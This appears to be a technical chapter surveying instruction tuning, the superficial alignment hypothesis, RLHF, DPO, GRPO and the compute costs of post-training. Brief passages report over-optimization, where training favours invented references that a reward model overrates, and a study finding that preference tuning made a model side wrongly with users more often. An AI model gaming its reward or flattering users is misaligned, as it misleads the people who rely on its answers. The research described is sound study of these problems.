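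This design tests models on new tasks but familiar subject matter. Two of the entailment tests use passages from Wikipedia, and nearly all of their examples overlapped with the base model's pretraining text. More than 97 percent of those overlaps were in the passages and not in the statements to be judged, so they probably didn't reveal the answers. A good result suggests that a model can follow an unusual request about ordinary text, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle even routine requests about specialized text such as hospital discharge notes.

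When neither model was given worked examples, FLAN, using the best template for each dataset, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Comparing FLAN with its own base model shows more directly what the tuning added. In this table, FLAN's scores are averages over several templates, and the base model's examples are 5 or 10 solved cases in the prompt.

| Held-out test | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
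|---|---|---|---|
| English to French (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| Trivia questions (% correct) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (% correct) | 53.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| Choosing the ending of a story (% correct) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

On translation and trivia, putting a few examples in the prompt improved the base model's results about as much as tuning it on dozens of other datasets. The base model could already do these tasks once the prompt made them clear. On the other two tests, FLAN beat the base model even when the base model had examples in its prompt.

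Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that resembled pretraining. Of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of them phrased as unfinished sentences, FLAN beat its base model on only three.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions themselves mattered, since training on many tasks might help without them. They tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs and another on inputs labeled with the dataset's name. Given instructions at test time, these models averaged 37.3 and 46.6 on four held-out task clusters, compared with 55.2 for FLAN.

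### Model size, number of tasks and wording

In the FLAN experiments, instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), published a month later, found no such limit. It introduced T0, an 11-billion-parameter model built on T5. Its developers trained a single model without four types of task: entailment, finding what a pronoun refers to, completing sentences, and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets despite being about one-sixteenth the size, and even a 3-billion-parameter version improved with tuning. The developers suggest that the results may differ from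 FLAN's because T5 had first learned to fill in missing words and because their prompts were more varied. For example, one prompt for a paraphrase task has the administrator of a question website ask whether two posts can be merged.

Like FLAN, T0 was a test of new tasks only. Its developers left out datasets that need specialist knowledge, such as biomedicine.

Both teams found that a wider range of tuning data helped. FLAN's average on held-out clusters rose as the researchers added tuning clusters, up to the seven they tried, although sentiment analysis contributed little. T0's median scores rose as its developers increased the number of tuning datasets from 39 to 49 to 55. Google later applied the method to a larger model and many more tasks to produce Flan-PaLM, which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence that the size and diversity of instruction data correlate with performance on unseen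 tasks.

Adding prompt templates made almost no difference to FLAN, but it helped T0. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread in scores between differently worded prompts on 7. Training on more datasets also raised T0's scores but did not reliably narrow that spread. Variety of tasks and variety of phrasing may therefore protect against different kinds of shift.

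### Instructions written by the model itself

People tend to write instructions for familiar research tasks, and writing them is expensive. For Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues wrote only 175 tasks and used GPT-3 to generate the rest. At each step, they prompted it with eight instructions, six written by people and two by the model, and it generated new ones. GPT-3 then generated an input and a response for each instruction. For classification tasks, it generated the label before the input, because otherwise it tended to produce inputs that all had the same label. A filter removed instructions too similar to existing ones.

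This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the responses were acceptable. In 54 percent of cases the instruction, input and response were all valid.

Tuning GPT-3 on these flawed data still raised its score on 119 unseen research tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned with human-written data, scored 40.8. GPT-3 tuned on a sample of T0's data scored 37.9. It trailed the model tuned on the flawed data by more on 252 practical requests, such as writing emails, that the researchers wrote and graded themselves.

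On the practical requests, generating more than 16,000 instructions brought little further improvement. Better responses helped more than additional ones of the same quality at that point, and replacing the responses with ones from a stronger version of InstructGPT improved the results by a further 10 percent.

### The case that tuning brings out existing abilities

Self-Instruct probably did not teach GPT-3 new knowledge, because GPT-3 itself generated all of the training data except the 175 seed tasks.

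*LIMA* (2023) tuned LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got competitive responses to a wide range of prompts. It used the 65-billion-parameter version, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). From this result, the paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. The paper also reported that the tuned model was less robust than commercial models, because an unlucky random choice of words or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak response.

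Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that base models and their chat-tuned versions assign to each token, as *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) recounts. The probabilities that shifted belonged mostly to stylistic tokens, according to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Suppose a tuned model answers a question about France with a polite opening and then "Paris". On this account, the base model would have been unlikely to write the opening, but once the opening was in place, it would have given "Paris" about the same probability as the tuned model did. Lin and colleagues also wrote a prompt that gets a base model to follow instructions without tuning.

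Tuning data may not need to include instructions. Chatterjee and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and colleagues suggesting that models can learn to follow instructions from responses alone, but think the result needs further validation. In their own experiments, models trained only on prompts, with a response weight of zero, often followed checkable instructions better than the base model did. If prompts or responses alone can produce some of the effect, the model probably learned much of the skill in pretraining.

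### The case that more data adds more than style

Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from chat, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right and wrong answers. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples for math, coding, instruction following, and questions that need several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

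P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 10, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 1.26. Within the range they tested, accuracy kept rising past the few hundred examples at which the hypothesis suggests it would level off. The curve has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't go above 100 percent.

They also compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 examples of the task being tested, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

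| Test | Tuned on LIMA data | Tuned on 1,000 task examples |
|---|---|---|
| School math problems | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Questions needing several steps | 21% | 36% |

In side-by-side comparisons of math responses, GPT-4o chose the LIMA-tuned model's response 84.4 percent of the time and the math-tuned model's 0.24 percent of the time. This casts doubt on the chat evidence, because a judge that favors a helpful tone can overlook whether a response solves the problem.

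GPT-4o also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. The sorting relied on the same judge, but the task was narrower and had separate instructions for each kind of error.

Adding more general instruction data can also keep helping. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025), the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on a chat benchmark rose steadily as the number of selected instructions grew from 10,000 to 50,000. LIMA's model was more than 40 times larger, so small models may need more examples.

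These results refute the claim that a few examples are enough for every task, but they don't show where the ability comes from. Tuning on 1,000 math problems may have taught Llama 3 to reason, or only to apply mathematics from its pretraining data step by step.

Another experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the two. They asked models questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3's pretraining data ended. The base model answered 8 percent of the direct questions correctly. A version tuned on multi-step questions answered 32 percent correctly, although its tuning data had no information about the events either.

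### Measuring how much information tuning has to add

The dispute lasted partly because nobody had defined "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of a computer program. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity is

C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

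The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of small weight changes, all of which count toward its length. The model itself and standard software libraries do not count. Under this definition, the hypothesis holds if short programs score highly on many tasks that would require very long programs without the model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones, which give an upper limit on its length. They used the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3. The untuned models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of a set of school math problems. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent. A 151-kilobyte program brought it to 78.4 percent, and much longer ones did little better.

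This explains how both sides could have good evidence. A few hundred bytes can be enough for most of the score, as LIMA would predict, while the last few points may take far more information, which fits the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found. The definition also answers an objection by Chen and colleagues, who found that tuning only a model's output layer was not enough for reasoning and concluded that reasoning is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found other programs that were shorter and more accurate, so the failure of output-layer tuning is weak evidence about how much information the model was missing.

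However, program length doesn't include the training data and computation the researchers used to choose the 545 bytes. An ability that takes few bytes to unlock can still be hard to reach in practice.

The same study compared base models with fully post-trained ones, whose training goes beyond instruction tuning. The base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best math score. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. But post-training also raised the best score the researchers reached with SmolLM3, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. Either post-training added some ability, or the search missed better programs for the base model. Both models had seen the training problems for this test during post-training, which could account for part of the effect.

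Work on reasoning models increasingly divides training between supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* argues that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier findings about chat suggest. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that a small amount of supervised tuning on the form of an answer was enough to prepare a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning. The paper predicts that larger models will need even less supervised tuning, but does not test this.

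## What does alignment tuning add?

Alignment tuning trains a model on judgments of responses, whereas instruction tuning gives it responses to copy. The judgments may come from people, other models or programs that check answers. Training on them makes the model's responses more useful to the people who rate them, and recent recipes use many of the same methods to improve the model's mathematics and programming.

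### What demonstrations leave out

SFT needs someone who can write a good response, but people can often judge responses they could not write. For example, a patient who couldn't explain a diagnosis clearly may still know which of two explanations is clearer.

SFT also never shows the model what to avoid. Its loss depends only on the probability of the demonstrated token, so it treats all alternatives alike. If a demonstration describes a drug as safe for "adults", the loss is the same whether the model puts the rest of its probability on "grown-ups", which is harmless, or on "everyone", which could be dangerous. A person comparing two complete responses would care a great deal about the difference. Lambert (2026) likewise explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT adjusts a model token by token, while preference tuning is based on judgments of whole responses and includes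 examples of worse ones.

The worse response in a preference pair can matter a great deal, as an experiment at the Allen Institute for AI shows. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on step-by-step reasoning. More SFT, on responses from the larger Qwen3 32B, lowered its average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO to train the model to favor those same responses over much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B raised the average to 72.9. The researchers suspect that the Qwen3 32B responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from, so copying them no longer helped, but the model could still learn from the contrast with a bad response. The score for following precise instructions, however, fell under both methods.

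### Turning comparisons into a reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), established the standard form of RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt from best to worst, which gave six to 36 pairs for each prompt.

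A ranking gives the order of the responses but not how far apart they are. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, fills this gap by assuming that each response has a score r and that the chance of a rater choosing response a over response b depends on the difference:

P(a over b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the rater should choose the first response 73 percent of the time. Adding 10 to both scores would not change that percentage.

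The reward model learns these scores. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, with the layer that predicts tokens replaced by one that outputs a single number. For a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, its loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

If the first response scores 2 and the second scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose the first and 1.31 when the rater chose the second. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the other's.

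A reward model can only be as consistent as its raters. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the four groups they were trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy and the choices of the fifth group with 69.6 percent accuracy, so they predicted a contractor's choice almost as well as another contractor would have.

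A single score also can't represent two groups with different tastes. If 60 percent of raters like short answers and 40 percent like long ones, the reward model will score short answers slightly higher, even for users who would prefer long ones.

### Raising the reward with PPO

The third step trains the language model to write responses that earn high scores. Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The aim is to maximize

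average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over training prompts and the responses that π writes to them. The number β sets the price of moving away from the SFT model. This price is useful because the reward model learned mostly from the SFT model's responses, and its scores for very different text may be unreliable.

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, predicts that score. The advantage A is the actual score minus the predicted score, so it is positive when the response did better than expected. Training then makes the response's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

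PPO also limits how much the model can learn from one batch of responses. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, if a token's probability starts at 0.10, the objective stops rewarding increases above 0.12 in a good response and decreases below 0.08 in a bad one. The model then has to generate new responses before the next large change. Clipping restricts the change in each round of training, while the KL penalty restricts the total distance from the SFT model. InstructGPT's training also mixed in ordinary pretraining text to limit the loss of earlier abilities.

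### Best-of-N sampling and over-optimization

A reward model can improve responses without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the weights unchanged but requires N responses for every request. The KL divergence from the original model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 nats for N = 16. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the winning responses, which Lambert describes as the most basic RLHF technique.

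Both best-of-N and PPO search for responses that score well, and a harder search is more likely to find responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 1 response in 100 contains an impressive but invented reference, and the reward model always ranks such a response first. With four candidates, the system returns an invented reference 4 percent of the time. With 100 candidates, it does so 63 percent of the time even though the average reward has gone up, a problem researchers call over-optimization.

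In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of optimizing a language model too far against an imperfect reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, had it label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimized a language model against a smaller reward model, its score from that model kept rising, but its score from the large one rose and then fell. Real training has no large reward model standing in for human raters, so developers need fresh human ratings or other tests to tell when to stop. They can also collect new comparisons on the current model's responses and retrain the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues note.

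### How DPO avoids the reward model

DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, pursues the same objective as RLHF directly from preference pairs. Its derivation starts from the model that would maximize the RLHF objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and increases them for responses with high rewards. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1.

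To see that π* is the best model, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Putting this into the RLHF objective for one prompt leaves

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other model can do better than π*.

Nobody can calculate Z(x), because there are far too many possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Replacing π* with the model in training gives the DPO loss:

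L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x))])

Suppose β is 0.1 and the two log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693.

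Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.474, even though the chosen response would then be less likely than before training. DPO only requires the gap between the two log-ratios to grow, so some probability can shift to responses outside the pair.

DPO also learns from pairs that developers collected beforehand, which may no longer resemble the model's responses as it changes during training. PPO scores new responses throughout training. Lambert reports that methods based on reinforcement learning still give better results, though they are harder to run and he says their advantage is hard to quantify. Developers can narrow the gap by building DPO pairs from their own model's responses, as the Tülu 3 team did.

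Two methods related to DPO simplify either the data or the training process. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single responses marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) extends the ordinary SFT loss with a penalty for favoring rejected responses, which combines SFT and preference tuning into one stage and removes the need for a reference model.

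### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same training methods as RLHF, but it optimizes for correctness instead of human preferences. A program checks each answer and scores it, so training needs no reward model.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It removes PPO's value function by having the model write a group of responses to each prompt and comparing each reward with the group's average:

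A_i = r_i − mean(r_1 … r_G)

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the two correct responses have an advantage of +0.75 and the other six have −0.25. Every token gets its response's advantage, and training uses a clipped objective like PPO's. If all eight responses are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

DeepSeek's original version also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes them +1.73 and −0.58 in this example. Ettinger and colleagues omit this division for Olmo 3 because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. They also discard groups in which every reward is identical and sample others to replace them. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they first had it attempt each problem eight times and dropped the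 problems it solved more than five times.

The last stage of Olmo 3's training combines verifiable rewards with scores from another model. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference and gives 1 or 0, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning still gets 1. For code, the program runs tests. For precise instructions, such as a word limit, it gives 1 only if the response meets every condition. Ordinary conversation has no such test, so Qwen3 32B scores those responses between 0 and 1.

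The team dropped the KL penalty and reports that this did not cause over-optimization. But an exact checker can still reward too little of what users want, since a response can have exactly three paragraphs and still be useless. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model only on checkable instructions, its conversational quality fell as its instruction scores rose. Training on all subjects together prevented the decline. Rewards during training were lower than in single-subject runs, but test results were similar or better.

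Developers now use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers much more heavily than in Tülu 3, which applied it to only about 10,000 prompts. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1's training began with more than 100,000 examples of reasoning, followed by a long round of this reinforcement learning. Its developers then filtered that model's responses to build a new SFT set of about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with reinforcement learning on both correctness and preferences.

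Training for several newer models starts with separate specialists, each given supervised tuning and reinforcement learning in one field. A final model then writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Kimi K3 was trained from nine specialists this way, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra from more than ten.

### Feedback from models and written principles

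For tasks without a right answer, another model can replace the human rater. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, did this to make an assistant less harmful. In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content, then criticized and rewrote each answer based on a written principle. The researchers used the rewritten answers for SFT. In the second stage, a model read two responses and chose the one that better fit a given principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, and the remaining steps followed RLHF. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

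Anyone can read and debate written principles, whereas the standards of 40 contractors are only implicit in their choices. However, a principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves most of the decision to the judging model, whose biases then enter the training data.

Some preference data involve no judgment of individual responses. In the Olmo 3 pairs described above, the response from the larger Qwen model always counts as the better one. This method takes little effort and is usually right, but the label is wrong whenever the smaller model gives the better answer.

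Developers also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) organizes its guidance around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency, and care. In the new version, honesty includes being truthful about what the model has done and what it is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Supporting human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style.

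OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, which in effect means behaving well under domain shift. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that the company acknowledges current models do not yet fully meet the new standard and is exploring other training methods.

### What raters preferred in InstructGPT

In the best-known early evidence for RLHF, raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The prompts came from OpenAI customers whose data was not in the training set. The smaller model was much better at doing what the customer had asked, though it contained no more knowledge than GPT-3.

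With both models at 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT's response over GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. Part of this improvement came from fine-tuning on demonstrations. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was fine-tuned only on demonstrations, shows more directly what the later stages added. Raters chose InstructGPT's response in 73 percent of those comparisons.

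Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 instruction data. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these models 78 and 79 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to a mismatch in tasks. Classification and question answering, common in academic datasets, made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. InstructGPT had therefore trained on prompts much closer to those in the test, so the result is as much evidence about the choice of data as about the value of preference tuning.

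On tasks such as summarizing, where the response should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic responses when the prompt asked for respectful language. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias, and it still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

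Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. But OpenAI hired both groups through the same companies, so the comparison tests only a small change in raters.

### Reading the gains stage by stage

Olmo 3's developers published scores after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, so each stage can be examined more closely. The table gives results for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning.

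| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| Precise instructions, familiar kinds (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Precise instructions, new kinds (IFBench) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
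| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

AlpacaEval is a win rate judged by a language model and adjusted so that longer responses don't have an advantage. DPO raised it by 27.5 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by about 10. Most of the improvement in competition math came from reinforcement learning. Knowledge changed little at either stage. Scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval vary by about a point between repeated runs, so the small changes on IFEval may be noise.

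Lambert describes preference tuning as mostly changing style, with a smaller gain in ability. DPO's effects on mathematics and programming here are too large to fit this description easily. They may depend on the preference data, since responses from a strong and a weak model differ in the quality of their reasoning as well as in tone. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, DPO also raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at a competition problem would be correct. This suggests that DPO did more than make the model choose its usual best answer more often, which would help a single attempt much more than it helped 32.

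Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, shows the effect of longer reinforcement learning. Its developers first stopped at 750 steps and later continued to 2,300.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Precise instructions, new kinds (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
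| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The longer run doubled the model's IFBench score relative to DPO. It also erased the gain from preference tuning on the conversation test, returning that score to exactly its level after SFT.

Because each stage starts from the previous one, these tables can't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved without DPO. Ettinger and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its average on ten benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both. Adding both gained 4.0 points, close to the 4.4-point sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the model learned mostly different things from the two stages. However, each average comes from a single evaluation run, and differences this small need to be confirmed with repeated runs.

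The Olmo 3 tables also begin after SFT, so they don't show what SFT itself contributed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) includes that step for the older OLMo 2 7B, on a test of recalling information from the prompt. The base model failed 194 times out of 400. Failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning, so the alignment stages added little on this basic skill.

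Benchmarks like these can also miss unintended changes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B wrongly sided with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that reinforcement learning did not remove the increase. Training only on preference pairs that a GPT model had judged led to less of this behavior than training only on pairs from a large and a small Qwen model.

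## What does each method cost in computing, memory and data?

Supervised tuning of a small model can take a few hours on one graphics processor (GPU). In 2022, alignment tuning needed only a percent or two of the computing that went into the base model. DPO and small RLHF runs still need little computing, but the largest reinforcement learning runs now take about as much as pretraining.

### Counting operations

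Almost all of a language model's computing goes into multiplying its weights by the numbers that pass through it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) breaks this work into three parts. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a sum, which takes two operations per weight. Training then works backward from the loss. It takes two more operations per weight to find how each layer's input affected the loss, and another two to find how the weight itself did. This gives a simple rule:

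training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter when a model is only being run, and about 6 when it is being trained. Reinforcement learning therefore takes about 10 operations per parameter for each token: 2 to generate the token, 2 for a frozen reference model to score it for the KL penalty, and 6 to train on it. DPO takes about 8 because it uses existing responses instead of generating new ones.

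The table applies these counts to a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Stage | Assumed training | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 79,000 | $157,000 |
| SFT | 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, seen three times (150 million tokens) | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 6 | $12 |
| DPO | 64,000 pairs of 500-token responses (64 million tokens) | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3 | $7 |
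| Reinforcement learning | 500 steps of 512 prompts, with eight 4,000-token responses to each (8.2 billion tokens) | 5.7 × 10²⁰ | 1,600 | $3,200 |

The last two columns assume $2 per GPU-hour and an NVIDIA H800, which can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second. Training reaches only part of that peak, a share called utilization. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, bases its cost estimates on a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and SFT. For reinforcement learning, its main text gives a range of 5 to 20 percent, but its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The table uses 30 percent for the first three stages and 10 percent for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning run takes about 90 times as many operations as SFT and, because its utilization is a third as high, about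 270 times as many GPU-hours.

These figures are for a single successful run. They exclude prompt tokens for DPO and reinforcement learning, the computers that check answers, and the work of writing the DPO responses. PPO would need at least 18 operations instead of 10 if its reward model and value function were as large as the main model, because it has to run the reward model and train the value function.

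The rule also omits attention, the step in which each token draws on all the tokens before it. For a model shaped like the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, attention adds about 7 percent to the operations that the weights require at 4,000 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, it takes more than twice as many operations as the weights do. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a way to reduce this computation. A small component that needs little compute selects 2,048 earlier tokens, and each token attends only to those selected for it.

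Published figures suggest that operation counts are accurate enough for planning. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its dollar estimate was much less accurate, at $2.9 million compared with the reported $5.6 million, because it was based on a lower price per operation.

Training can take more GPU-hours than predicted, partly because of lost time. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, the main pretraining run of 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 780,000 GPU-hours. It took about 977,000, including crashes and restarts.

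### Why generating responses takes so long

Generation accounts for 2 of the 10 operations in reinforcement learning, but it often takes most of the time. A model has to finish one token before it can start the next, and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for every token. At two bytes per weight, that is 14 gigabytes for the example model. For each token of a single response, an NVIDIA H100 takes about 4 milliseconds to read the weights and about 0.014 milliseconds to do the arithmetic.

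When a GPU generates many responses together, it can read the weights once per step for all of them. However, each response needs its own cache of information about earlier tokens. In a model shaped like the original LLaMA 7B, a 4,000-token response needs about 2 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte GPU has room for about 30 responses at once. Newer models have smaller caches, but they also tend to generate longer responses. Training avoids the problem because the response is already complete and the GPU can process all its tokens together.

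Generation takes a larger share of the time when responses are longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 percent for a coding model and 91 percent for a math model with responses capped at 16,000 tokens, and more than 95 percent with caps of 32,000 or higher. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports only 49 percent for Qwen3-32B, using prompt and response lengths from real Microsoft Azure traffic. Lengthening the responses to imitate extended reasoning raised the share to 58 percent.

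In both of these studies, training waited for a whole batch of responses, which can leave most of the GPUs idle while a few very long responses finish. Newer systems run generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs, so the model trains on responses from a slightly older version of itself. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared a system that streamed responses continuously with one that worked in batches. The streaming system reached about the same final performance with less computing.

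Generating responses still takes most of the hardware. For Olmo 3, generation used 5 to 14 times as much computing as the weight updates. The system in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) uses three machines to generate responses for each one that trains, and keeps 672 attempts in progress. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a peak capacity of 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training. Beam's post-training involved more than 100 million attempts at tasks, many of them long sequences of actions with software tools.

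### What has to fit in memory

Training a model takes about eight times as much memory as running it. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients (the directions in which the loss changes) and one of their squares. A typical setup stores the following for each parameter:

| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight used in calculations | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
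| More precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| Adam's two averages | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of each batch, and the amount depends on the batch size and the length of the text.

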